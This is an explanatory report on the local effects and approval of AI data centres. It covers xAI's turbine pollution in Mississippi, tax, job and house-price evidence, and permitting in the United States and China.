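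xAI placed the turbines for its second data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state lets mobile generators run for less than a year without an air permit. The number of turbines there grew from 18 in summer 2025 to 57 by June 2026, Route Fifty reported.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite data to measure the turbines' effect on nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides. It compares levels within 5 km of the turbines with levels over similar land 10 to 20 km away, then compares that difference in April to July 2026 with the difference on the same days and hours in the previous two years.

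Satellite measurements show that nitrogen dioxide near xAI's turbines rose by about half, the most unusual increase among 656 US urban locations. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same increase. This is strong evidence that the turbines caused it, although the satellite measured the whole column of air above the area, not just the air people breathe.

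About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 km away, outside the affected area, so it did not record the increase.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines emit about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. Using a model, they estimate that the fine particles formed from these gases cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. A second model gives 6.0 deaths, and the first gives 8.5 with a newer estimate of how deadly the particles are. The calculations leave out asthma, ozone and the particles that the turbines emit directly, so the full harm is probably greater.

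About half of the estimated deaths occur more than 150 km away, because the particles take hours to form. The modelled risk of death for any one neighbour is therefore small. But neighbours breathe the most nitrogen dioxide, and the estimate excludes the gas's direct effects.

Most of this pollution is avoidable. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Turbines without it produced 78% of the site's electricity but 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues calculate that SCR on a new turbine would prevent harm worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but less than its cost over a single temporary deployment. Mississippi has little financial reason to require SCR, since more than 80% of the estimated deaths occur in other states.

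Mississippi's governor and the US Justice Department sided with xAI in a lawsuit brought by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The department cited national security. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Mississippi has separately approved a permanent power plant at the site, and the plant's permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

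By mid-2026, companies were developing 189 GW of US gas-fired capacity to power data centres directly, nearly double the figure at the start of the year. Many of these plants may never open. Almost half of the proposed generating equipment is engines or simple turbines, which pollute more per unit of electricity than the most efficient gas plants.

### Property taxes and tax exemptions

Data centres can bring local governments a lot of tax revenue and need few services. Virginia counties tax the land, the buildings and the computers inside, and the sites add no children to local schools. Wheeler says Prince William County expected about $65 million from data centres in its 2020 budget and expects about $550 million in its 2027 budget, or roughly $1,100 a year for each resident. Neighbouring Loudoun County has depended on them for longer. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that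 data centres supplied about 31% of Loudoun's local revenue.

That dependence carries a risk. Computers lose value quickly, so a county's revenue can fall if owners stop replacing them or if prices drop.

Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a summary of research by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright. The state loses most of this money, while counties collect the property tax, so a project can benefit its county but leave the state worse off. Local property-tax reductions, known as abatements, shrink the county's gain.

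A tax exemption pays for itself only if it attracts data centres that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Bahar and Wright find that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale sites, and conclude that power, land and fibre matter more to those companies. A small tax difference could still sway a company choosing between two sites with equally good power. In counties with colocation sites, incentives equal 62% of construction investment, so they may influence where those sites go.

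Data centres may not lower homeowners' taxes. Realtor.com found that property-tax rates near large data centres dipped for two years and then rose to about 7% above their starting level, while rates in similar places fell slightly. This does not show that data centres caused the increase. A county may also spend the extra revenue from data centres on schools or roads instead of cutting rates.

### How many jobs data centres create

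A hyperscale facility often costs more than $1 billion, while rural data centres often have fewer than 100 permanent staff, according to Georgia Tech. A site matching both figures would create at most one permanent job for every $10 million invested. Construction employs far more people, but only for a few years.

Forecasts that developers commission are usually higher. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing infrastructure in Brazil, cites one for a 100 MW AI data centre that would cost 25 billion reais, or roughly $5 billion.

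| Estimate | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Permanent jobs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, rural site costing $1 billion | not stated | often under 100 | under 0.1 |
| Bahar and Wright, typical county | not stated | 100–200 | not stated |
| Forecast for Brazil | 12,560 | 1,860 | about 0.4 |

The Brazilian forecast uses an input–output model. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that such models start with jobs at the site, then add jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' spending. The model does not show whether those workers would otherwise have worked elsewhere or live near the site.

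Bahar and Wright studied employment by comparing places that gained a large data centre with places where developers announced one and then cancelled it. This comparison helps because counties with data centres were already growing faster than others. Over ten years, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, but from a small base. Wages did not change.

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, whose Georgia Tech study of electricity prices appeared earlier, found much larger effects. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, report these changes after a county's first data centre opened, relative to similar counties without one:

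| Outcome | First three years | Longer term |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +0.9% | +3.5% |
| Wages | +1.1% | +5.0% |
| Number of business establishments | +1.0% | +4.7% |

Employment rose by 4.1% in metropolitan counties, which already have contractors, suppliers and skilled workers, but hardly changed in rural ones.

In a county with 100,000 jobs, Yue and Zeng's 3.5% would be 3,500 jobs, many times the 100 to 200 that Bahar and Wright find. Part of the gap is because Yue and Zeng count jobs in every industry. But the median first data centre in their sample was only about 10 MW, and one that small is unlikely to create thousands of jobs. Their estimate probably also reflects later data centres and other growth in the same counties.

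*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also finds lasting gains in total employment. Its fibre-based method accounts for other local growth, so it is more likely that data centres caused at least some of the gains. The size of the gain is uncertain, and rural counties have the least reason to expect one.

Developers can fairly reply that a data centre's main product is computing, which supports jobs in many other businesses. But most of those jobs are elsewhere, so the argument is stronger when applied to a whole country than to the town next to the site.

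### House prices

Studies of whole counties or regions mostly find that house prices stay the same or rise, while a study of homes close to large sites finds a small fall.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) | 2023 sales across northern Virginia | Higher prices closer to data centres |
| Bahar and Wright | Areas with completed and cancelled projects | 2–5% higher |
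| Realtor.com | 43 ZIP codes with a new large site, and similar ones without | 1% higher in the first year, no difference by the second |
| Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* | Homes within 1.5 miles and 5–10 miles away, Virginia and Texas | No effect near small sites, 1.3–1.8% lower near larger ones |

The George Mason result is only a correlation. Data centre developers and homebuyers both favour places with good roads, reliable utilities and nearby jobs, so homes there might have been expensive anyway.

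Liu's Princeton University thesis is the most useful of these studies for understanding the effects on immediate neighbours because it follows prices before and after a data centre opens. Rents near larger sites also fell, which suggests that living there became less pleasant. But a master's thesis by van Tilburg found that prices near data centres in the Netherlands rose by an average of 5.27%. Dutch sites and housing shortages differ from American ones, so both results could be right.

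### Why the county can gain while its neighbours lose

A data centre's harms fall mainly on people who live nearby, while the whole county shares the revenue. Suppose 1,000 homes worth $500,000 each stand within 1.5 miles of a large data centre, and each loses 1.5% of its value. Each owner loses $7,500, for a total of $7.5 million. A county that earns tens of millions of dollars a year from the site could afford to compensate them, but it normally spends the money on services for everyone, including residents ten miles away who don't hear the hum.

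House prices also don't reflect all of the harm, because buyers can hear fans but may not know about nitrogen dioxide where no monitor measures it.

New large data centres in the US are increasingly opening in poorer areas. Realtor.com found that ZIP codes with new large data centres had above-average incomes from 2020 to 2023, but that those opening in 2026 are mostly in areas with incomes below the national median. This may help explain why campaigners now see a general tendency to build in poorer communities that earlier studies did not find.

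### Confidentiality and trust

Confidentiality agreements, a common complaint in local disputes, can also keep residents from learning how a site will get its power or how loud it will be. Residents may then doubt what officials tell them later.

In Memphis, officials negotiated with xAI for months before the public announcement in June 2024 and gave few details afterwards. Residents noticed xAI's turbines on their own. When aerial photographs showed 35, the mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 running. Opponents publicised these images, but the discrepancy still gave residents good reason to distrust later assurances.

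Negotiating in secret can save a developer months, but it can also lead to lawsuits that delay construction. In Botetourt County, Virginia, where Google plans a data centre, a resident sued the county board, its economic development authority and Google's property developer under open-meetings and open-records laws. In November 2026 a judge halted construction and ordered a public hearing (Dickens, 2026, *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing*).

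Yue and Zeng find that opposition is more common where data centres already operate, so experience of them does not seem to reassure people. Residents may dislike what they have seen, or they may face more proposals.

### Setbacks, sound limits and payments to neighbours

A setback is a minimum distance between a data centre and nearby homes or property lines. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving a fan from 250 to 1,000 feet away makes it about 12 decibels quieter. But a square 1,000-acre campus with a 1,000-foot setback on every side needs about 1,700 acres in total.

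Setbacks do little to protect people from turbine pollution. Around the Southaven site, the increase in nitrogen dioxide was still half as large about 3.9 km (2.4 miles) from the turbines. Pollution controls such as selective catalytic reduction (SCR) would help people there far more than any setback a county could realistically require.

In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises the people around a site money, jobs or limits on its operations. State legislators included such agreements in some 2026 bills on data centres, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. A Memphis ordinance similarly reserves 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the neighbourhoods closest to its facilities.

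Memphis groups that had campaigned for the money continued to challenge xAI's permits after the council approved the ordinance in August 2025. In Southaven, which is outside the city and gets none of this revenue, hundreds of people attended a hearing in February 2026 and nobody spoke in favour of xAI. Hearings and lawsuits attract committed opponents, so they cannot show whether the payments softened other residents' views. A survey of the same neighbourhoods before and after such an agreement could show whether views changed.

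## Who must approve a data centre in the United States, and how long does it take?

A data centre in the United States needs approval from several bodies. A city or county decides whether the land can be used for one, a utility or grid operator decides when it can have power, and a state agency usually issues a permit for its generators. Most projects need no federal permit. The grid connection normally takes longest, at five to ten years in many places, although a zoning dispute can last as long.

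Suppose a developer wants to build a campus with a 300 MW grid connection on farmland at the edge of a town. At the IEA's cost per gigawatt, it would cost $12 billion to $15 billion. The developer may need six kinds of approval:

| Approval | Who decides | Time | When it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council or county board | Legal limit of 60–120 days in Minnesota and 12 months in Virginia; about 3 years for the Digital Gateway | At once |
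| Site plan | Planning staff or commission | Legal limit of 140 days in New Jersey | Usually after zoning |
| Grid study and connection | Utility or grid operator | 1 year for the study under a PJM proposal; 5–10 years in total in many places | At once |
| Water service | Local water utility | About 6 years in Lebanon, Indiana; 20 years or more for some new sources | At once |
| Air permit | State or local agency | Normally 90–180 days for a minor source in Virginia; federal limit of 1 year for a major one | Once the developer has chosen the generators |
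| Federal permit, if any | Often the Army Corps of Engineers | 45 days under a general wetlands permit; 1–2 years for a longer environmental review | Once the layout is known |

Many of these figures are legal deadlines rather than typical decision times. The period generally starts only when officials accept an application as complete, and developers often agree to extend it because the application would otherwise be refused.

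### By-right zoning, special-use permits and rezoning

A zoning code divides a town or county into districts and lists what owners can build in each. Where the code allows data centres by right, staff check a project against written standards and must approve it if it complies, so it may go ahead without a public hearing or a vote by elected officials. Loudoun County, Virginia, allowed data centres by right in several districts until March 2025, when its board began to require a public hearing and a vote on new ones.

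A special-use permit, also called a conditional-use permit or special exception, covers a use that the zoning code allows only case by case. A board holds a hearing and decides whether the project meets general standards, such as compatibility with its neighbours. It can attach conditions on noise, height or generator testing. In most states the board must base a refusal on evidence about those standards, so a developer can challenge a refusal that rests only on the project's unpopularity.

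The farmland in the example is probably zoned to allow neither route, so the council would have to rezone it. Rezoning changes the local law, and elected members can refuse it on almost any reasonable policy ground. Courts seldom overturn such a refusal, and in some states residents can force a referendum on an approval. The discretion given to elected members let the board in Peculiar, Missouri, vote unanimously for a data centre and then unanimously against it six months later.

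State law often limits how long a local zoning decision can take. A Minnesota city or county has 60 days to decide a zoning request and can extend that by 60 days. If it misses the deadline, the request counts as approved. Virginia allows 12 months unless the developer agrees to more. The Prince William Digital Gateway took about three years from the landowners' first approach to the rezoning vote. The courts then took more than two years to decide that the county had not given proper notice.

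### Site plan, water and air permits

The site plan shows the buildings, roads, drainage and distances from neighbouring land. The review is mostly technical because the zoning decision has already settled whether a data centre can go there. For sites of more than ten acres, New Jersey allows 95 days for preliminary approval and 45 days for final approval.

The water utility has to confirm that it can supply the site on its peak day. A 300 MW connection supports about 260 MW of computing at a PUE of 1.15. With evaporative cooling and the assumptions used earlier for a 100 MW load, the campus would need about 4.7 million gallons on that day. If the utility can spare this much, the two sides only have to negotiate a contract. Otherwise, the developer may wait years for a new treatment plant or choose dry cooling.

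The Clean Air Act requires a permit before many new sources of pollution can be built, under a procedure called New Source Review. States issue most of these permits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025 but only 184 such permits for them, mostly for backup diesel engines. Another 21 applications were under review.

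A 300 MW campus is large enough to need an air permit. At the ratio used earlier, it would have about 120 diesel generators, which would emit 144 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year if each ran for 100 hours. Regulators usually assume 500 hours for an emergency generator, which would bring the total to 720 tonnes. In areas with clean air, a site like this generally counts as a major source at 250 US tons (227 tonnes) and then faces a stricter review. The developer can avoid the stricter review by accepting a binding limit on running hours. In areas with poor air quality, the threshold is 100 US tons (91 tonnes) or less, so even 144 tonnes would exceed it.

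If the developer builds a gas plant on site, the air permit matters much more, because the plant runs all year. The plant may also need a pipeline, which would need its own approvals.

### The grid study and connection

The Congressional Research Service notes that the federal government has no standard process for studying large new customers. A 300 MW site would probably connect to the high-voltage transmission system. The transmission provider, or a local utility that owns the equipment, does the study. The developer then signs a contract before the utility builds any upgrades.

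The grid study is usually the shorter part of getting connected. In November 2026, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A one-year study doesn't help much if the site then needs a new transmission line. States approve most transmission routes, so the line needs separate hearings and can meet opposition of its own.

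### Which steps run in parallel

The developer can request the grid study, the water supply and the rezoning at the same time. The site plan normally has to wait for the zoning decision, and construction has to wait for the site plan. The developer can also apply for the air permit during these steps, but that application sometimes depends on the zoning. In Virginia, for example, an application for a new source of air pollution is incomplete until the local government certifies that the site complies with its ordinances.

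If rezoning takes 12 months and the site plan another 140 days, the developer has local approval after about 17 months. With two to three years of construction, the campus would be ready after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. If the grid connection took five years, the finished campus would stand idle until then, and a faster zoning decision would not have opened it sooner.

If rezoning takes three years, as it did for the Digital Gateway, the buildings would be ready after about five and a half to six and a half years, later than a five-year grid connection. Zoning can also be the slowest step where power is available quickly, for example at a retired power plant that still has its lines.

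### Where a moratorium gets its legal force

Local governments have only the powers that their state gives them. Most can regulate land use to protect health, safety and welfare, and this power is the legal basis for moratoriums. Some states have laws that specify when local governments can impose a moratorium and how long it can last. In others, courts decide whether the general zoning power is enough to allow one.

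California lets a city or county adopt an emergency moratorium for 45 days if four-fifths of its governing body votes for it, then extend it to a total of two years. This explains the 45-day ordinances that Hunter describes in Oakley, Indio, Desert Hot Springs and Imperial County. New Jersey forbids moratoriums on development unless there is a clear and imminent danger to public health, and limits those moratoriums to six months. Virginia's Supreme Court held in 1975 that Fairfax County had no power to suspend applications for site plans. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so they have little legal basis for a pause.

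The US Constitution also sets limits, because it requires governments to pay for private property they take. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but added that moratoriums longer than a year may deserve special scepticism. The typical one-year moratorium on data centres is therefore fairly safe from such claims, while the one in Independence County, Arkansas, which runs through 2031, is more vulnerable.

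A moratorium also has little effect on projects that are well advanced. A developer who has a valid permit and has spent heavily on construction usually has a vested right to finish, and some states protect a project once the developer files a complete application. A county's moratorium does not apply in neighbouring counties. A voter-approved ban lasts longer than a moratorium, but it must still stay within the powers that state law gives the local government.

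### States that override local refusals, and states that stop projects

States give local governments their power over land use and can take it back. West Virginia went furthest in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which exempts data centres that the state certifies as "high impact" from local zoning, noise, lighting and other land-use rules. The law gave the host county 30% of the property tax from such a site and sent most of the rest to the state. A county there can lose both the power to reject a data centre and much of the tax revenue that leads other counties to accept one.

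The National Association of Counties (NACo) promises in *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act* to defend counties' authority over data centre siting and zoning. It also wants counties to have a formal role when federal agencies review a project.

Other states have done the opposite. New York's year-long moratorium on new hyperscale sites would stop the 300 MW campus even in a town that wanted it. The pause on grid connections in Texas has a similar effect, and it matters more there because counties can't use zoning to refuse a project. In Maine, the governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, which left the decision with towns.

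Several states review particular effects of data centres without banning them, as Minnesota does with water. California's Energy Commission treats a data centre's backup generators as a power plant if they exceed 50 MW. Its simpler procedure is available only up to 100 MW, so a 300 MW campus would not qualify.

In April 2026 Virginia passed a law, effective 1 July, that requires the strongest available controls on diesel generators at new and expanding data centres. Developers including Amazon, Google and Vantage filed 19 applications in time to use the older standards, according to *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law* in Oil & Gas Watch, which an environmental group publishes. A long gap between passing a rule and enforcing it can therefore lead developers to apply sooner to avoid the rule.

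### Why Washington has limited reach

Federal law has no general permit for a data centre. Most are large buildings on private land, and state and local governments regulate such buildings. Under the Federal Power Act, states also make most decisions about where to put power plants and transmission lines. Federal regulators can approve some interstate lines when a state does not, but only in areas the Department of Energy has designated. In December 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that the department had not finalised any designations.

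The example campus would need a federal permit if the developer filled wetlands or built on federal land. The Army Corps of Engineers has general permits for small wetland losses, and a developer can usually proceed under one if the Corps has not objected within 45 days of a complete notice. A larger loss needs an individual permit and an environmental review. Federal approval is more common for the energy supply. A new nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

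States do much of the work of applying federal environmental law. McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency announced it would not write nationwide rules specifically for the AI industry and would leave most water and air decisions to state and local governments.

### Executive Order 14318 and FAST-41

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, in July 2025. It directs federal agencies to speed up their reviews of data centres that add more than 100 MW of demand, and of the power plants, lines and pipelines that serve them. Because the threshold is based on demand, the example campus would qualify even if it built no power plant. McGuireWoods incorrectly describes the threshold as 100 MW of new generation.

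The order also offers financial support to qualifying projects with at least $500 million of committed investment. It presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger an environmental review. According to Power Magazine, it directs the Army Corps to develop a nationwide wetlands permit for data centres and lets agencies list the projects on the FAST-41 programme's dashboard.

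FAST-41, a process created by a 2015 transport law, coordinates the federal agencies reviewing a large project and publishes a timetable for their decisions. A "transparency project" gets only the public timetable. The timetable can embarrass a slow agency, but it does not relax the legal tests. FAST-41 is useful to a pipeline that needs permits from several federal agencies, but it does almost nothing for a data centre waiting for a county board's approval.

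The federal government has more control over data centres on federal land, because it decides as the landowner. The day after Trump signed the order, the Department of Energy named four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants. Developers there would still need power and air permits. *A Comparative Guide to the Changing Planning Landscape for Data Centers* (2026), by Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, a law firm that advises developers, warns that federal support does not guarantee local approval.

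### What FERC is changing for large customers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, while states regulate sales to final customers. A data centre connected directly to the transmission system involves both jurisdictions. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to write rules for connecting large customers. The request alarmed state regulators because FERC had never claimed jurisdiction over such connections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

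FERC took a more cautious approach on 18 June 2026, when it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones. It asked them to address faster studies, fair division of transmission costs, and data centres that share a site with a power plant. They also had to consider new services for customers that can cut their demand, and a way to study new power plants near large customers.

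Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any rule. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) said this protected FERC in court for the time being, because it had not yet used the power that states dispute. Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) reports that the orders fell short of what the administration wanted.

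PJM planned to cut power first to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November, five months after the original orders.

FERC can approve new procedures faster when a grid operator asks for them. In January 2026, FERC approved a special study process for very large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. It approved a second, conditional version in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026). Reforms like these could shorten the study for the example campus, but the utility would still have to build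 the upgrades.

### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

The biggest recent change in federal permitting is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. The Act speeds up environmental reviews, makes interstate transmission lines easier to approve, and limits the federal government's power to withdraw a permit once it is final. It also covers pipelines, nuclear plants, wind farms, mines and transport projects.

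The law's most direct effect on data centres is that they must pay the transmission costs regulators assign to them, and utilities must obtain financial guarantees before they build, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). FERC has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose the detailed rules. These requirements could add a step before the utility starts work for the example campus.

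Energy Secretary Chris Wright went further, telling reporters that for a new data centre "you've got to develop power to supply it" (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026). *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the bill's main Democratic sponsor described a duty to pay for electricity and grid upgrades. That is different from a duty to build a power plant.

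The Act would help data centres by enabling more power lines and power plants, since power is what they usually wait for. But it leaves zoning to local governments. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both environmental campaigners' claim that the Act is a giveaway to data centres and some supporters' claim that it would not help them at all.

The more serious objections concern what agencies can do after they approve a project. Earthjustice, which litigates for environmental groups, argues in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the bill would make permits hard to reverse, even if a later administration concludes that they broke the law, and would stop agencies from considering new science. But it praises the bill's reforms of the transmission grid, and St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission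 lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that other opponents consider those reforms vital.

| Federal measure | Effect on a data centre | Effect on power plants and lines |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14318 | Faster federal reviews if it needs any, access to some federal land, possible financial support | Faster federal reviews if they serve a qualifying data centre |
| FAST-41 | A public timetable for any federal permits | The same, but more useful because they need more federal permits |
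| FERC's June 2026 orders | Possibly faster and clearer grid studies | Possibly joint studies with nearby large customers |
| The December 2026 Act | Must pay assigned transmission costs and provide guarantees | Faster reviews, easier approval of interstate lines, permits that are harder to withdraw |

### The case for faster approval

County boards answer only to local voters, even though data centres serve people all over the country. If every county refuses a data centre for good local reasons, the country may end up with too few. Developers also say that unpredictability hurts them as much as slowness. Requirements vary by state, and McGuireWoods argues that companies need realistic timelines and rules that don't change during a project.

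On 31 August 2026, Trump wrote that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". The evidence on local economies gives this claim little support, especially in rural counties, which gain few permanent jobs.

The Digital Gateway is the closest example of review that only added delay. The two years of litigation over public notice were wasted for anyone who still wanted the project. Clearer notice rules and a short deadline for deciding lawsuits would prevent much of this delay without taking away the county's vote. Supporters of local control can reply that the notice rules exist so that residents can take part, and that voters had turned against the project anyway.

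### The case for local control

Neighbours bear most of the harm from a data centre, and local officials often know about problems that a distant agency would miss, such as the limits of Newton County's water supply. Those officials also have to answer to residents for their decisions. Tim Cline, a lawyer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, advises developers that "local consent, permits and zoning are not formalities".

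Review exposed a problem in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where pollution estimates put two gas-fired systems just below the threshold for stricter review. State regulators questioned the estimates, which a quick approval could have accepted at face value. Oracle later switched to fuel cells.

However, state air regulators mainly found the problem, with help from public comments, so the case supports careful technical review more than it supports a local veto. The xAI site in Southaven, Mississippi, also supports technical review. xAI ran temporary turbines there for months without an air permit, and the state required pollution controls only when it reviewed a permanent plant.

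A county can give developers more certainty and still keep control by choosing suitable land in advance. It could allow data centres there by right, with written limits on noise, peak water use and generator hours, and require a vote everywhere else. Residents would have a say when the county wrote the rules, and developers would know whether they could build before they bought land. The main risk is that the rules go out of date. A county that wrote its standards for a single 20 MW building could have to approve a 300 MW campus.

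## How does China approve and site data centres?

In China, local governments compete for data centres while the central government restricts them, which is nearly the reverse of the United States. City and county officials control the land and most of the permits, and they gain from the investment. Beijing limits where companies build, how much energy they use and which chips they install. Residents can comment on some projects and claim compensation for land, but they can't vote out the officials who approve a project.

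### The steps for a large project

To build the previous section's 300 MW campus in China, a private company would first file the project with the local development and reform commission. These commissions are part of the economic planning system headed by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). Under a State Council regulation in force since 2017, the company enters the project's name, location, size and cost on a government website. The filing takes effect once the information is complete, so this step is normally quick.

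NDRC rules from 2023 require an energy-conservation review for any project that would use at least 5 million kWh a year, and the company cannot start construction until the project is approved. Provincial officials review projects that use more than the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of coal a year, or about 81 million kWh of electricity. A 300 MW campus that drew half its connection capacity would use about 1,300 million kWh a year, so the province would decide. A 2025 revision added an assessment of carbon emissions.

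The company also needs land, which it can't buy outright. The state owns urban land, and village collectives own most rural land. Typically the city or county takes the land from the collective, pays compensation and then sells a right to use it for up to 50 years. Taking more than 35 hectares of cropland requires approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. At the 350 to 700 acres per gigawatt mentioned earlier, the campus would cover 42 to 85 hectares, so it would need that approval if the site were all cropland.

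Local officials decide which companies can bid for the land. *Delivering data centres in China*, by the investment firm Actis, describes a lengthy pre-qualification process with the local government before a company may bid. Local governments treat a data centre as an industrial investment that should produce continuing output, and they judge bidders on that basis.

The environmental assessment can be a full report or a shorter form, depending on the expected impact. The law gives officials 60 days to decide on a report and 30 days on a form, and only the report requires public consultation. A substation below 500 kilovolts generally needs only the form. Finally, a state-owned grid company connects the site. In some parts of China, the connection takes longer than building the data centre, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg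 report that draws on BloombergNEF research.

### How long the approvals take

The longest documented step is obtaining land-use rights, which takes up to 18 months and requires multiple permits, according to Chayora, a developer of data centres in China. A Chayora executive told the trade publication Light Reading about negotiations with several levels of government over land, water, planning and power. These accounts are not independent of Actis, which owned 63% of Chayora at the time, and they describe a foreign-backed company's experience before the current AI boom.

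A large Chinese company building in a favoured location probably waits less time for approval. In 2022 Guizhou province and the Lingang district of Shanghai offered land grants, discounted energy and fast-tracked approvals, according to Orbital Materials' *Wasted Power*, a company blog.

| Step | Who usually decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Project filing | City or county planning commission | Effective once the information is complete |
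| Energy review | Provincial planning commission | Generally 20 working days, extendable by 10, plus time for experts |
| Land | City or county sells the right; province or State Council approves the taking of farmland | Up to 18 months, according to Chayora |
| Environmental assessment | City or county environment bureau | Legal limit of 30 or 60 days |
| Grid connection | State-owned grid company | Longer than construction in some places |

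Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite images to study a data centre campus that the company VNET is building in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The first five buildings each took about a year from land clearing to operation, and the next four are on track to take about two years each. These times exclude any steps before the land was cleared.

### East Data, West Computing

China's government announced a national system of computing hubs in 2021 and launched the East Data, West Computing programme in 2022. That year, about 80% of the country's computing capacity was in the east, while 70% of its renewable energy was in the west. The programme tries to move work that can tolerate a delay, such as training models and storing data, to the west. Services that need an instant response, such as autonomous driving, stay near their users.

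The programme designates ten data-centre clusters within eight hubs. In its 2022 approvals, the NDRC set a maximum power usage effectiveness (PUE) for each cluster and required companies to fill at least 65% of their racks on average.

| Hub | Clusters | Maximum PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 1.25 |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu, and a zone on Shanghai's border | 1.25 |
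| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau | Shaoguan | 1.25 |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu and Chongqing | 1.25 |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 1.2 |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger, which includes part of Ulanqab | 1.2 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 1.2 |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 1.2 |

US facilities that serve AI equipment average about 1.15, so a modern AI campus in a cool climate should meet these limits easily. The limits mainly exclude older designs and small server rooms.

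Companies in a hub get easier access to land, tax incentives and other financial support, according to *China eases restrictions on foreign ownership*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith. The Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the Eastern Data Western Computing Plan* reports that by August 2024 the government had put 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) into the programme and attracted more than 200 billion yuan of investment in total.

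### How far computing has moved west

*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that most new capacity goes to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. It cites a government research institute's 2025 data, which rank provinces by the chips they host. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, comes first, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast, then Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

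However, more than half of China's planned data-centre capacity is in the north and north-west, according to BloombergNEF, which expects that area to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028. BloombergNEF's figures cover unfinished projects, so they are compatible with the earlier finding about existing chips.

Ulanqab counts as a western site but is close to Beijing. A fast train from Beijing takes about 100 minutes, and data makes the trip in 2.1 milliseconds, according to People's Daily's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing hub* (2026). The city offers cheap land and wind power and is close enough for most of Beijing's computing needs. Its success is therefore weak evidence that computing will move to places much further from the coast.

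Cheap electricity is a smaller advantage than officials suggest. Electricity for China Mobile's AI data centre in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, cost about 290 million yuan in 2025, more than 70% of the centre's operating expenses. But operating expenses exclude the building and the chips. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW facility over three years.

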